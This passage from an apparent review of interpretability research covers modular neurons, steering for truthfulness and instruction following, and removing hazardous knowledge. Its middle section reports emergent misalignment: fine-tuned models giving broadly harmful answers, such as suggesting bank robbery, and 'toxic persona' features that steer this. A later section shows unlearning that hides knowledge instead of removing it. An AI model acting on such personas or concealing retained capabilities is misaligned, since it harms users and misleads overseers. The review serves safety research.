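*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* makes the strongest case for separation. The study examined the neurons inside the MLP blocks and used more tasks and larger models. Its six models came from four families and had 24 to 123 billion parameters. Eight tasks tested language, 20 tested formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine tested physical reasoning and nine tested social reasoning. Hanna and colleagues would count what this paper calls formal reasoning as functional.

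Every question has an altered version with a different right answer. For example, "132 − 129 =" becomes "130 − 129 ="; a question about a rubber duck, which floats, becomes one about an iron chain, which sinks; and Ali wins a competition and feels joyful in one version, but loses it and feels sad in the other. The analysis has four steps.

1. Run both versions and record the activation of every MLP neuron at the last token before the answer.
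2. Use attribution patching to estimate each neuron's effect on the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one, summed over all questions in the task.
3. Keep the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, which is between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.
4. For every pair of tasks, divide the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either.

The average overlap was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. To check that the neurons affect behaviour, the researchers took the top neurons for one task. While the model worked on another task, they replaced these neurons' activations with those from the altered version of the question. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points when both tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 when they didn't.

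| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

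Language neurons were the most selective, with 44 times as much effect inside their domain as outside it. The localizer study lacked this specificity. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference in accuracy lost was not statistically significant.

The researchers illustrate the separation with one hand-picked example, a question about a rubber band left in a hot car. Here they zeroed a larger set of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, the top 5% for a domain. Without its language neurons, the model still correctly predicted that the band would pull back more weakly, but its grammar was faulty. When they zeroed the physical-reasoning neurons instead, it wrote grammatical sentences with wrong predictions.

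### GPT-2 and shared vocabulary

Tasks in one domain use similar words, so the overlap might reflect subject matter instead of reasoning. To check this, the researchers first repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small, which can handle the language tasks but not the others. It got both versions of a question right 77% of the time for language, but only 3 to 9% of the time for the three kinds of reasoning. Guessing would give 25%, and GPT-2 did worse on reasoning because it tended to give the same answer to both versions. Overlap within domains was still 2.67 times the overlap across them, but without the language tasks the ratio fell to 1.57 and was barely distinguishable from chance. The researchers conclude that the separation depends on the model being able to do the tasks.

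One small model is weak evidence for that conclusion. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, so the top 0.1% is only about 37 per task, and the overlap between such small sets is a noisy measure. GPT-2 also differs from the other models in size, age and training, as well as in ability. An early checkpoint of one of the large models would be a fairer comparison.

The second control is more convincing. An algorithm sorted the tasks into four clusters by neuron overlap, and the clusters matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance. Sorting the tasks by the similarity of their prompts gave lower scores. Counting shared words gave 0.12, and two measures of similarity in meaning gave 0.36 (based on words) and 0.39 (based on whole sentences). Comparing the vectors that represent the prompts' words in Qwen2.5-32B before its first layer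 gave 0.04.

Belonging to the same domain still predicted overlap after the researchers controlled for each kind of similarity. But the effect was much smaller when they controlled for the meaning of whole sentences (0.14) than when they controlled for any of the other three measures (0.38 to 0.47). Subject matter therefore probably explains only part of the grouping.

None of these controls compares the tasks' answers. The neurons were scored just before the answer, by their effect on which answer the model ranks first. Csordás and colleagues had found that shared outputs encourage shared weights. Nine of the 20 formal tasks are arithmetic, and some of the code tasks also end in a number. Neurons that raise the scores of particular numbers could link these tasks even if the reasoning before the answer differed. They couldn't easily link arithmetic to the logic tasks, whose answers are statements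 or "Yes" and "No".

### How separate the groups are

An overlap of 12.9% within a domain is lower than the word "module" suggests. For two sets of 1,311 neurons, it means about 300 in common, so more than three quarters of each task's top neurons are not among the other's. Across domains, an overlap of 3.0% means about 76 shared neurons. That is clearly fewer than within a domain, but two random sets would share only one or two, so tasks in different domains are not independent.

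The overall averages are also weighted towards formal reasoning, which has 20 tasks and so supplies 190 of the 290 pairs within domains. This domain has the highest overlap and the largest loss of accuracy. If each domain counts equally, the average overlap within domains is about 11%, and the average loss is 19 points instead of 25.9.

The separation decreases as the sets grow. The table shows the overlap in all six models and the accuracy lost in Qwen2.5-32B, with each domain weighted equally.

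| Neurons kept per task | Overlap within and across domains | Ratio | Accuracy lost within the domain and in others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% and 2.4% | 5.4 | 15.0 and 1.2 points |
| 0.1% | 12.9% and 3.0% | 4.3 | 18.3 and 2.0 points |
| 1% | 9.8% and 4.7% | 2.1 | 29.0 and 6.2 points |
| 5% | 14.1% and 10.2% | 1.4 | 43.0 and 16.6 points |

Removing 5% of the neurons does far more damage than removing 0.1%, so neurons further down the ranking matter too, and the domains share many more of these than of the top neurons. This helps reconcile the study with the one by Hanna and colleagues, whose circuits had to be large enough to perform a task almost by themselves. Such circuits include general machinery that a list of the most important neurons leaves out. The 46-task study did not test whether its top neurons could perform a task alone, so its evidence only concerns whether they are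 necessary.

Even the evidence for necessity depends on the intervention. The replacement activations come from a question with a different answer, so they push the model towards a wrong answer as well as removing information. When the researchers used mean ablation in Qwen2.5-32B, the loss within formal reasoning shrank from 32.9 points to 8.0, and within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8. Losses in other domains were still smaller than these, so the pattern remained. But the model can usually answer a physical question without the information in another physical task's top neurons. Khemais's distinction between patching and deletion applies here, because patching these neurons can change the answer much more often than removing their information does.

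The researchers chose the four domains based on networks in the human brain. They acknowledge that many of the tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner, so how they assigned tasks to domains is partly a hypothesis. They also set the clustering algorithm to produce four groups. A good match between these groups and the domains shows that this division fits the models well, but another number of groups might fit as well or better. Task design may also contribute to the match, since seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples before the question.

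The study locates statistical groups of neurons. The top neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the same middle and late layers, although language also has many in the early ones. The groups also don't occupy separate areas within a layer, because the order of neurons in an MLP block is arbitrary. Shuffling them along with their weights doesn't change what the block computes. Regions in the usual sense require an added notion of distance, as in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026), where a spatial training objective produced language, reasoning and theory-of-mind areas on a simulated tissue.

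### Damage to whole weight matrices

Damage to an entire layer of an ordinary model therefore affects neurons from every group. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) studied damage at this coarser scale in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*. Aphasias are language impairments caused by brain damage, and their symptoms vary by type. In five models with about one billion parameters each, the researchers set between a quarter and all of the weights in one matrix of one layer to zero. Each layer has seven kinds of matrix, four in attention and three in the MLP block. An AI model then checked 112,426 outputs for symptoms from a clinical test adapted to text.

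Damage to MLP and attention components had similar effects overall. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of outputs after MLP damage and 56.8% after attention damage. The mix of symptoms differed slightly but reliably. MLP damage more often led to vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while attention damage more often led to garbled words and false starts. No symptom's frequency differed by more than a few percentage points, which is far too small a difference to suggest that one component handles meaning and the other fluency.

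The depth of the damage had a more visible effect. Problems with grammar and meaning were most common after damage to early layers, while problems with sounds and fluency peaked about 60% of the way through the network. Damage beyond about 70% had almost no effect. In a seven-billion-parameter model, removing a component from a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, so a search for language one layer at a time would have found nothing. The researchers had to damage several layers at once.

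Roll and colleagues also scored 6,000 texts by people, most of whom had aphasia. Unclear meaning appeared in 45.2% of these texts but only 14.4% of the models' outputs, while repetition loops appeared in 10.9% of the human texts and 43.4% of the outputs. Some of the models' repetition occurs because the main experiments always chose the most likely next word. In a smaller set of texts labelled by clinicians, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classical type of aphasia, compared with none of 255 model outputs.

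These differences limit the claim in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* that the organisation of language models mirrors that of the brain. They don't contradict the paper's measurements, because Roll and colleagues damaged whole matrices in much smaller models and tested only language. A model's most important neurons for grammar and arithmetic could be largely separate, and damage to the model could still cause failures not seen in any human patient.

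## Truthfulness, instruction following and misaligned behaviour: steering from many places

A language model can have the knowledge to answer a question correctly and still repeat a popular misconception. Truthfulness, instruction following and misaligned behaviour are tendencies in how a model uses its abilities, and they are what safety researchers most want to locate. If a few attention heads determined whether a model's answers are truthful, a developer could monitor or strengthen those heads. Researchers usually test whether a location controls a tendency by steering. They add a vector to the activations there while the model writes, and check whether the answers change as expected.

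### Sixteen heads for truthfulness

Inference-time intervention (ITI), a well-known method, seemed to locate truthfulness in 16 attention heads. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) repeated the experiment on Alpaca-7B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads each. It tested the model on TruthfulQA, 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions.

1. Give the model a question with a true or a false answer, followed by an unrelated question, and record every head's output at the last token.
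2. For each of the 1,024 heads, train a probe to predict from its output whether the answer was true.
3. Keep the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.
4. For each of these, take the average output after true answers minus the average after false ones. Add a multiple of this difference to the head's output at every token the model writes.

Judge models then scored the answers for truth and informativeness. The main measure was the product of the two scores, since a model could avoid every falsehood by saying nothing useful.

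In the original ITI experiments, steering these 16 heads made answers more truthful, and steering all 1,024 did no better. As a control, the 2025 study also steered 16 random sets of 16 heads. This worked much less well and often had no noticeable effect, which seemed to confirm that the chosen heads were special.

But both the choice of heads and the steering vectors came from the same activations. If a head's probe is inaccurate, the difference between the averages may be mostly noise. Steering a random head could therefore fail because its vector is bad, even if that head is as suitable for steering as any other.

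### The best edit at a given set of heads

To separate the place from the quality of the vector, the researchers trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. They paired a true answer $y^+$ with a false answer $y^-$ to the same question $x$, and minimised

$$\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_0(y^+|x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_0(y^-|x)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2$$

where $\pi_0$ is the probability that the original model gives to an answer and $\pi$ is the probability after the edit. With $\tau = 0.1$, the last term is 5. Training then aims to multiply the odds of the true answer over the false one by $e^5$, or about 148, and no further. The limit helps to protect the rest of the model's behaviour.

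The edit itself had to act through the chosen heads. If $o$ contains the outputs of all the heads in a layer, and $W_h$ is the matrix that turns head $h$'s output into a vector in the residual stream, the edit adds

$$(a^\top o)\sum_{h\in S} W_h b_h$$

to the stream. $S$ is the set of chosen heads in that layer, $b_h$ is a trained vector for each of them, and the trained vector $a$ sets the strength of the edit. ITI has the same form, but with a fixed strength and with average differences in place of $b_h$.

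When the edit could act through every head, the answers were almost perfectly truthful and informative, far better than with ITI. The researchers took this as the best that fine-tuning the whole model could achieve. The best edit at the 16 heads chosen by the probes did about equally well, but the best edits at 16 random heads were often just as good, even though the same random sets had failed under ITI. The success at the probe-chosen heads is therefore not strong evidence that truthfulness is located there.

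Editing sixteen heads might allow too much freedom, so the researchers also tried editing single heads. They sampled 24 at random, and for five of these, editing that head alone matched fine-tuning the whole model. None of the five had an accurate probe.

The single-head edits are not entirely local. Only $b_h$ is restricted to the chosen heads, while the strength $a^\top o$ can depend on every head in the layer, so an edit acts through one head but can use information from the 31 others. The other 19 heads also fell short, so not every head works. The heads chosen by the probes still had a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the test compares the probabilities of given answers instead of having the model write its own.

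### Control and location

An edit for truthfulness only has to move the shared residual stream in a direction that later layers turn into the desired answers. The same is true of edits to facts, which succeed even in layers where tracing finds nothing. Each head in Alpaca-7B can write in 128 independent directions, so many heads can probably approximate a useful one.

An invented network shows why control over a behaviour doesn't establish where it comes from. Suppose an answer is true when

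$$s = 3A + 2B - 2$$

is above zero. Head A is 1 on questions the network answers truthfully and 0 on the others, while head B is always 0. On a question where A is 0, the score is −2 and the answer is false. Setting B to 2 raises the score to 2 and makes the answer true. B can therefore make every answer true, yet it plays no part in the unedited network. Removing B changes nothing, and a developer who monitored B would see zero before every lie.

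A successful edit at B shows that some change there can produce true answers. Claiming that truthfulness is located at B also requires evidence that the network's own answers depend on what B does. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* notes that monitoring truthfulness through a small set of heads would require those heads to be unique, or at least necessary. Weaker meanings of "located" may be useful for other purposes, but the researchers see none that would apply to a place that is no better than a random one.

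### Instruction following: thresholds and sums

Comparing a model before and after training is a more direct way to find where that training put a tendency. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for instruction following, mainly in Llama-3.2-3B. They copied the weights of one head or neuron from the instruction-tuned model into the base model, kept the prompt the same, and measured how much of the tuned model's internal state this reproduced.

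To define that state, they compared activations on prompts with and without an instruction, such as to write only in capitals. The average difference gave a direction $v$. If $F$ is the similarity between a model's activation and $v$, the effect of unit $c$ is

$$E(c)=\frac{F(\text{base with } c \text{ from tuned})-F(\text{base})}{F(\text{tuned})-F(\text{base})}$$

averaged over prompts. If the similarity is 0.10 in the base model, 0.50 in the tuned model and 0.14 after the transplant, the unit restores 10% of the difference.

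On the capitals task, activation patching, which copies activations instead of weights, identified mostly heads in the middle layers, while weight patching identified neurons in early layers. Removing a few of those heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it. Removing the early neurons reduced performance more, and restoring them recovered more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the heads collect and pass on a signal that the early neurons help to create. When they traced the inputs of the 20 most important heads, the neurons they found overlapped by 51% on average with those from weight patching. For the other five tasks in this model, the overlap was between 25% and 48%.

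Removing neurons before the layer where the researchers measured $v$ also had a different effect from removing neurons after it. No single upstream neuron accounted for the behaviour, but removing a fairly small group could make it collapse abruptly. The effects of downstream neurons were roughly additive.

Suppose that ten upstream neurons each add 1 to a signal, and that later heads pass the instruction on only if the signal reaches 7. Removing up to three neurons leaves the behaviour unchanged, but removing a fourth ends it. If ten downstream neurons each add 0.5 to the scores of capital letters, each removal lowers those scores by 0.5. A search that removes one neuron at a time will therefore find the downstream neurons and miss the upstream ones. Backup heads cause a similar error, but in this example no neuron has to change its behaviour to compensate for another.

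The evidence for this threshold comes mainly from the capitals task. The broader division between heads and neurons recurred across six tasks, including writing without commas and adding a title, but the particular neurons mostly differed between tasks. When Sun and colleagues restored the 2,000 upstream neurons found for one task, performance usually recovered most on that task. They left out the other tasks in their benchmark because the directions they extracted were too weak, so the findings may not apply to instructions without a strong direction. Weight patching also can't detect neurons that instruction following depends on but the tuning left unchanged.

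### A persona behind misaligned behaviour

Instruction tuning is meant to change behaviour broadly, but narrow training can do so by accident. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes how models fine-tuned to write insecure code also misbehaved on subjects unrelated to coding. This effect, first reported in 2025, is known as emergent misalignment. According to a Japanese summary, Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions after the fine-tuning and to none before it. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

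In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for features behind this change in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of the base model.

1. Run the model on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and keep the 1,000 features whose average activation rose most across nine fine-tuned models.
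2. Steer the original model with each feature by adding its direction at every token, and have a judge model score the answers.
3. Adjust the strength for each feature so that no more than 10% of the answers are incoherent, and keep the ten features that cause the most misalignment.

The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several of the other nine related to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. OpenAI reports that subtracting it almost completely suppressed the behaviour in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal information. The increase in this feature's activation alone also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across the advice and code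 domains studied.

The separation failed for some human-written training datasets. After fine-tuning on them, GPT-4o gave somewhat incoherent and misaligned answers, even though the toxic persona feature was not very active. Wang and colleagues think this is probably a different effect, but a low reading on the feature still doesn't rule out bad behaviour. They also knew in advance which behaviour they were looking for, and auditors searching for hidden behaviour can't assume they will know this.

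Other features can control the same behaviour. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features whose activation had fallen most. The feature that fell furthest was most active at the marker that opens each assistant reply. Turning this "assistant persona" feature back up reduced both misalignment and incoherence to below 1% in all the misaligned models. Many of the features that could undo misalignment had little ability to cause it in the original model. OpenAI therefore describes them as protective, and the toxic persona feature as a driver of misalignment.

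Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, selected the features differently. They used 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers to the same prompts to estimate how much each feature had contributed to the misaligned answer. Their method, a form of attribution patching, favours features that are influential and unusually active, so it gives better evidence about what the model uses than steering alone does. It also identified more features that could steer the behaviour than comparing activations did.

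The top feature in that search was active on outraged political writing. It was also the top feature for a different fault, in which a model endorses a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, so a single feature can control a behaviour without being specific to it.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found persona features in four open-weight models, so they aren't unique to GPT-4o. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models, and could bring misaligned models back close to their original misalignment rates.

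### How general the direction is

Soligo and colleagues (2025) found a direction by taking a fine-tuned model's average activation during misaligned answers and subtracting its average during aligned ones, a method that needs no dictionary of features. According to Wang and colleagues, adding this vector made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it made many different misaligned models more aligned. Directions extracted from models with different training data were also similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles.

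In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) showed that this agreement depends heavily on the format of the training data. They compared models trained on advice, on insecure code, and on odd tastes such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some of the data as code without changing its content.

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
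|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad medical and bad financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and odd tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and odd tastes as code | −0.12 |

In the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, 4.48% of answers were misaligned. Removing the direction found in that model reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the one found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. A direction found in one misaligned model may therefore fail to repair another, or even make it worse. The experiment compared only these three conditions, so it doesn't show whether removing an arbitrary direction would also have increased misalignment.

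Li and colleagues also dispute the idea that fine-tuning activates a general evil persona. They measured the distance between each test prompt and the average training prompt in the original model's activations. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were simply told to act evil showed no such consistent pattern. This doesn't contradict the steering results in GPT-4o, because a persona feature could have a strong effect when researchers add it everywhere, even if fine-tuning activates it mainly on prompts that resemble the training data.

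Other work gives further reasons for caution. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion (2026)* studied a related kind of misalignment and found separate directions for different domains rather than a single "evilness" vector. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly misaligned and realigned a 14-billion-parameter model. They found that abrupt changes in the fine-tuned weights, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, did not consistently track the model's behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike (2026)* says the reason for the broad generalisation is still contested, and cites evidence that measured rates of misalignment change substantially with the judge and the threshold.

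### Many writers and readers for one direction

Even where one direction does control a behaviour, the parts of the network that produce and use it can be widely spread. Let $v$ be a direction of length 1, and let the residual stream be the sum of a starting vector $x$ and the outputs $c_1$ to $c_n$ of the components so far. The amount of the stream that lies along $v$ is

$$v^\top x + v^\top c_1 + v^\top c_2 + \dots + v^\top c_n$$

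This is a single number, no matter how many components contribute to it. If 50 components each add 0.1, the total is 5, and removing one component lowers it by only 2%. Subtracting $5v$ from the stream cancels all 50 contributions at once, even if we don't know which components made them. Any number of later components can respond to the total. The direction is compact in the same sense as the ten directions in the modular addition network, which hundreds of neurons help to produce.

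In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) searched for the attention heads that write a misalignment direction. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations, and extracted a misalignment direction from each model at layer 23. Then they copied the output of each of 368 attention heads in earlier layers from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far the activations moved towards that direction.

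Three heads were among the top five in all three models. Haseeb and Tahir tested each model's top five by replacing those heads' outputs with those of the original model while the fine-tuned model wrote its answers. The last row of the table is the shift towards the direction that these heads produced in the original model, divided by the full shift between the two models.

| | Medical | Financial | Sports |
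|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers, fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Five random heads replaced | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |
| Share of the shift from the top five heads | 22% | 48% | 52% |

Random heads did little here, although they had worked well for truthfulness, because the two experiments tested different things. The truthfulness study trained the most effective edit it could find at each place. Haseeb and Tahir only restored what the original model would have done at the chosen heads. This tests whether the fine-tuned model depends on those heads, so their result is better evidence of location.

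However, the evidence points to only a partial location, because about half of the shift in the financial and sports models, and most of it in the medical model, came from outside the selected heads. The search left out neurons and MLP blocks. The selected heads may also be passing on changes from earlier layers, like the heads in the instruction-following study. The answers came from only nine prompts, and all three fine-tuned models started from the same original model, so the same heads may not matter in other models.

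Further training can also bring back misalignment after researchers block the features linked to it. In *BLOCK-EM (2026)*, a penalty discouraged fine-tuning from changing such features at layer 20. But after two passes through the financial data, about 32% of the model's answers were misaligned. Copying in the original model's activations before layer 20 reduced the misalignment more than copying them in at layer 20 or later. The misalignment that returned therefore seems to depend partly on changes in the earlier layers.

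## Hazardous knowledge: removing it and training it into a known place

Further training can also bring back hazardous knowledge, such as how to break into a computer network, after developers have tried to remove it. If developers publish a model's weights, users can remove any outside filter, so the model itself has to lack the knowledge. Removal is also a practical test of whether the knowledge has been located. If it is in known parts of a network, deleting those parts should remove it, and neither a reworded question nor further training should bring it back.

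Most attempts to remove hazardous knowledge use unlearning methods, which retrain a finished model without first locating the knowledge inside it. The retraining uses two collections of text, one to forget and one to keep. Researchers usually judge the result with *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four possible answers, so a model without this knowledge should score about 25%. A good method brings the score down to that level without lowering scores on other tests.

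The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse to make the unwanted text less probable. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which came out together with the benchmark, scrambles the model's activations instead. In the form that Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) give in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, it minimises

$$\lVert \phi(x_{\text{forget}}) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert \phi(x_{\text{keep}}) - \phi_0(x_{\text{keep}})\rVert^2$$

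where $\phi(x)$ is the activation at one layer, $\phi_0(x)$ is the same activation before the clean-up and $u$ is a fixed random direction. The constants $c$ and $\alpha$ set the length of the random vector and the weight of the second term. The first term turns activations on hazardous text into noise, and the second leaves other text alone. Nothing in the formula requires the weights to lose any facts, so a low score could mean that the facts are gone or only that the model can no longer get from the question to the answer.

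### Low scores with the knowledge still there

Shone and Dunlap's conclusion that most unlearning methods hide knowledge comes from testing published models, which had undergone various kinds of unlearning, on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. A Chinese press account, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the figures. In the usual format, where the model picks a letter from A to D, some of the 23 models scored close to 25%. When Shone and Dunlap also compared the probabilities the models gave to the full text of each answer, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right answer first for most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

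Measurements of the neurons showed that unlearning methods hide an answer in one of two ways. With the first group of methods, text about cybersecurity acts like a backdoor trigger and disrupts the model's computation as soon as it appears. This group includes the methods that look most successful in the letter format. The second group consists of gradient ascent, its relatives NPO and SimNPO, and TAR, a method designed to withstand later fine-tuning. With these methods, the right answer seems to form partway through the layers, and something close to the output then suppresses it. Unlearning made some neurons that are active on all text 3 to 50 times as active, and up to hundreds of times as active with TAR.

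Shone and Dunlap's tests on ordinary facts suggest what a real loss looks like. In 15 of 18 cases, they had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to remove a fact. When they interfered with the neurons that encode who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges instead of García Márquez, an answer that fitted the remaining clues. In most of the unlearned models, by contrast, the preferred answer to most questions didn't change. The other nine models may not have lost the knowledge either, since a trigger that disrupts a model's whole computation would also disrupt how it ranks the answers.

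Earlier evidence came from testing models' answers rather than examining their internals. As 新智元 recounts, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger (2024) retrained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts, then tested them on other forgotten facts that can't be inferred from the first set. Accuracy on the second set returned to 88% of its original level, so those facts must still have been in the weights. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which models seemed to have forgotten on standard tests, but not after researchers changed the questions and prompts. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, concludes that nobody can yet certify that an unlearning method has removed knowledge rather than concealed it.

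### Reserving weights for one subject

Facts involve many neurons that other facts also use, so there may be no set of parts whose deletion would remove only the hazardous knowledge. The alternative is to decide before training where the knowledge will go. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a general way to do this.

1. Reserve some of the network's weights for the hazardous subject.
2. Label the training texts that deal with it.
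3. When the network reads a labelled text, compute the gradient (the change to each weight that would reduce the error), but multiply it by a mask that is 1 for the reserved part and 0 elsewhere. Only the reserved part learns from the text.
4. After training, set the reserved weights to zero.

Labels are never perfect, and reserved weights can handle missed texts better than filtering, the seemingly simpler approach of removing labelled texts from the training data. Suppose a network predicts some fact with strength $c + r$, where $r$ comes from the reserved weights and $c$ from all the others. Both start at zero, and training reduces the error $(1-c-r)^2$. Labelled texts can change only $r$, which rises to 1, and deleting the reserved weights then removes the fact completely. If an unlabelled text with the same fact appears after $r$ has reached 1, the error is already zero, so $c$ doesn't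 change. If it appears when $r$ is only 0.5, it raises $c$ and $r$ equally, and $c$ can end at 0.25, in which case a quarter of the fact survives the deletion. With filtering there are no reserved weights, and the texts that the filter missed can raise $c$ to 1.

Researchers call this effect absorption. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured it in small models at Anthropic, using a variant called selective gradient masking. The original method blocks gradients at the activations, which also distorts updates to other weights and still lets some of the knowledge through. The variant instead blocks updates to the weights themselves. It also runs some of the harmless text with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Texts with uncertain labels train the whole network as usual.

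Researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with the aim of removing its Spanish. They deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish text. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. Even without labels or masks, Spanish text produced its largest updates in the reserved weights, relative to their size, so the cause may be stronger than the shrinking error in the invented example.

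In a more realistic experiment, the researchers removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters, trained on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. They compared this model with two others trained on filtered data. The weak filter dropped only articles labelled as biology, while the strict one also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general knowledge, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model. It also learned more slowly, as if 5 to 6% of the computing power had been wasted. The slowdown was greater in the Spanish experiment, where the model's English was about as good as that of a filtered model 80% of the way through training.

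Shilov and colleagues then retrained the Wikipedia models on biology until they predicted it as well as a model that had never lost it.

| Method of removal | Biology text needed to regain the subject |
|---|---|
| RMU after training | 13 million tokens |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

The original training data contained only about 137 million tokens of biology, so the masked model had to be retrained on two thirds of that amount. This is close to learning the subject from scratch, and quite different from RMU. The masked model's small lead over the weak filter is less meaningful because the masked model was also slightly worse in general. When the researchers accounted for this by retraining a less fully trained filtered model, the two models converged in the later stages.

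These models are too small to answer WMDP questions better than chance, so Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text. They removed harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, and biology made up a larger share of the data than a real hazard probably would.

### From 254 million to five billion parameters

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea in models with 50 million to five billion parameters. Their method, GRAM, adds a small MLP block to each layer for every subject that a developer may want to switch off. A text on virology runs through both the main block and the virology block. The virology block always learns from it, while the rest of the network learns from it only some of the time. Switching off a subject's blocks should leave a model that resembles one trained without that subject.

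In the main experiment, a model with 800 million parameters was trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. With a subject's blocks on, the model was about as good at that subject as a model trained on it in the normal way, and with them off it was about as bad as a model never trained on it, so one training run replaced five. GRAM's results stayed close to those of data filtering in models of up to five billion parameters. When only some of the texts had labels, GRAM removed the subjects far better than filtering did, which agrees with the Spanish experiment.

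GRAM does not strictly confine a subject to its block. In the 800-million-parameter model, half of the batches on the restricted subjects also updated the shared weights. Roland and colleagues chose this because the blocks alone learn the subject less well. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering and much better than unlearning, but the test was mild, with about half a million tokens per subject. They expect that a better-equipped attacker could partly restore a subject even in a filtered model.

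### Holding most weights at zero

Gradient masking requires someone to specify the subject in advance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers tried to make all of a network's computations easier to locate. They forced most of the weights to be zero during training, which removed most of the connections between parts of the network, so each behaviour had to run through the few that remained.

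To measure the effect, they pruned models down to the smallest circuit that could still perform each of a set of simple tasks. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. The sparse models' circuits were also necessary, since removing a circuit's few units badly damaged performance on its task even with the rest of the network intact. More accurate circuits needed more connections.

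*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many of the surviving weights can be interpreted individually, which is far less common in ordinary models. An ordinary network can do anything a sparse network of the same shape can, so the restriction cannot improve the best possible network and may make it worse. The follow-up study describes the sparse models as keeping "some" ability to model language. Matching an ordinary model's predictions therefore takes a larger sparse network, and the 16-fold comparison does not account for the extra size.

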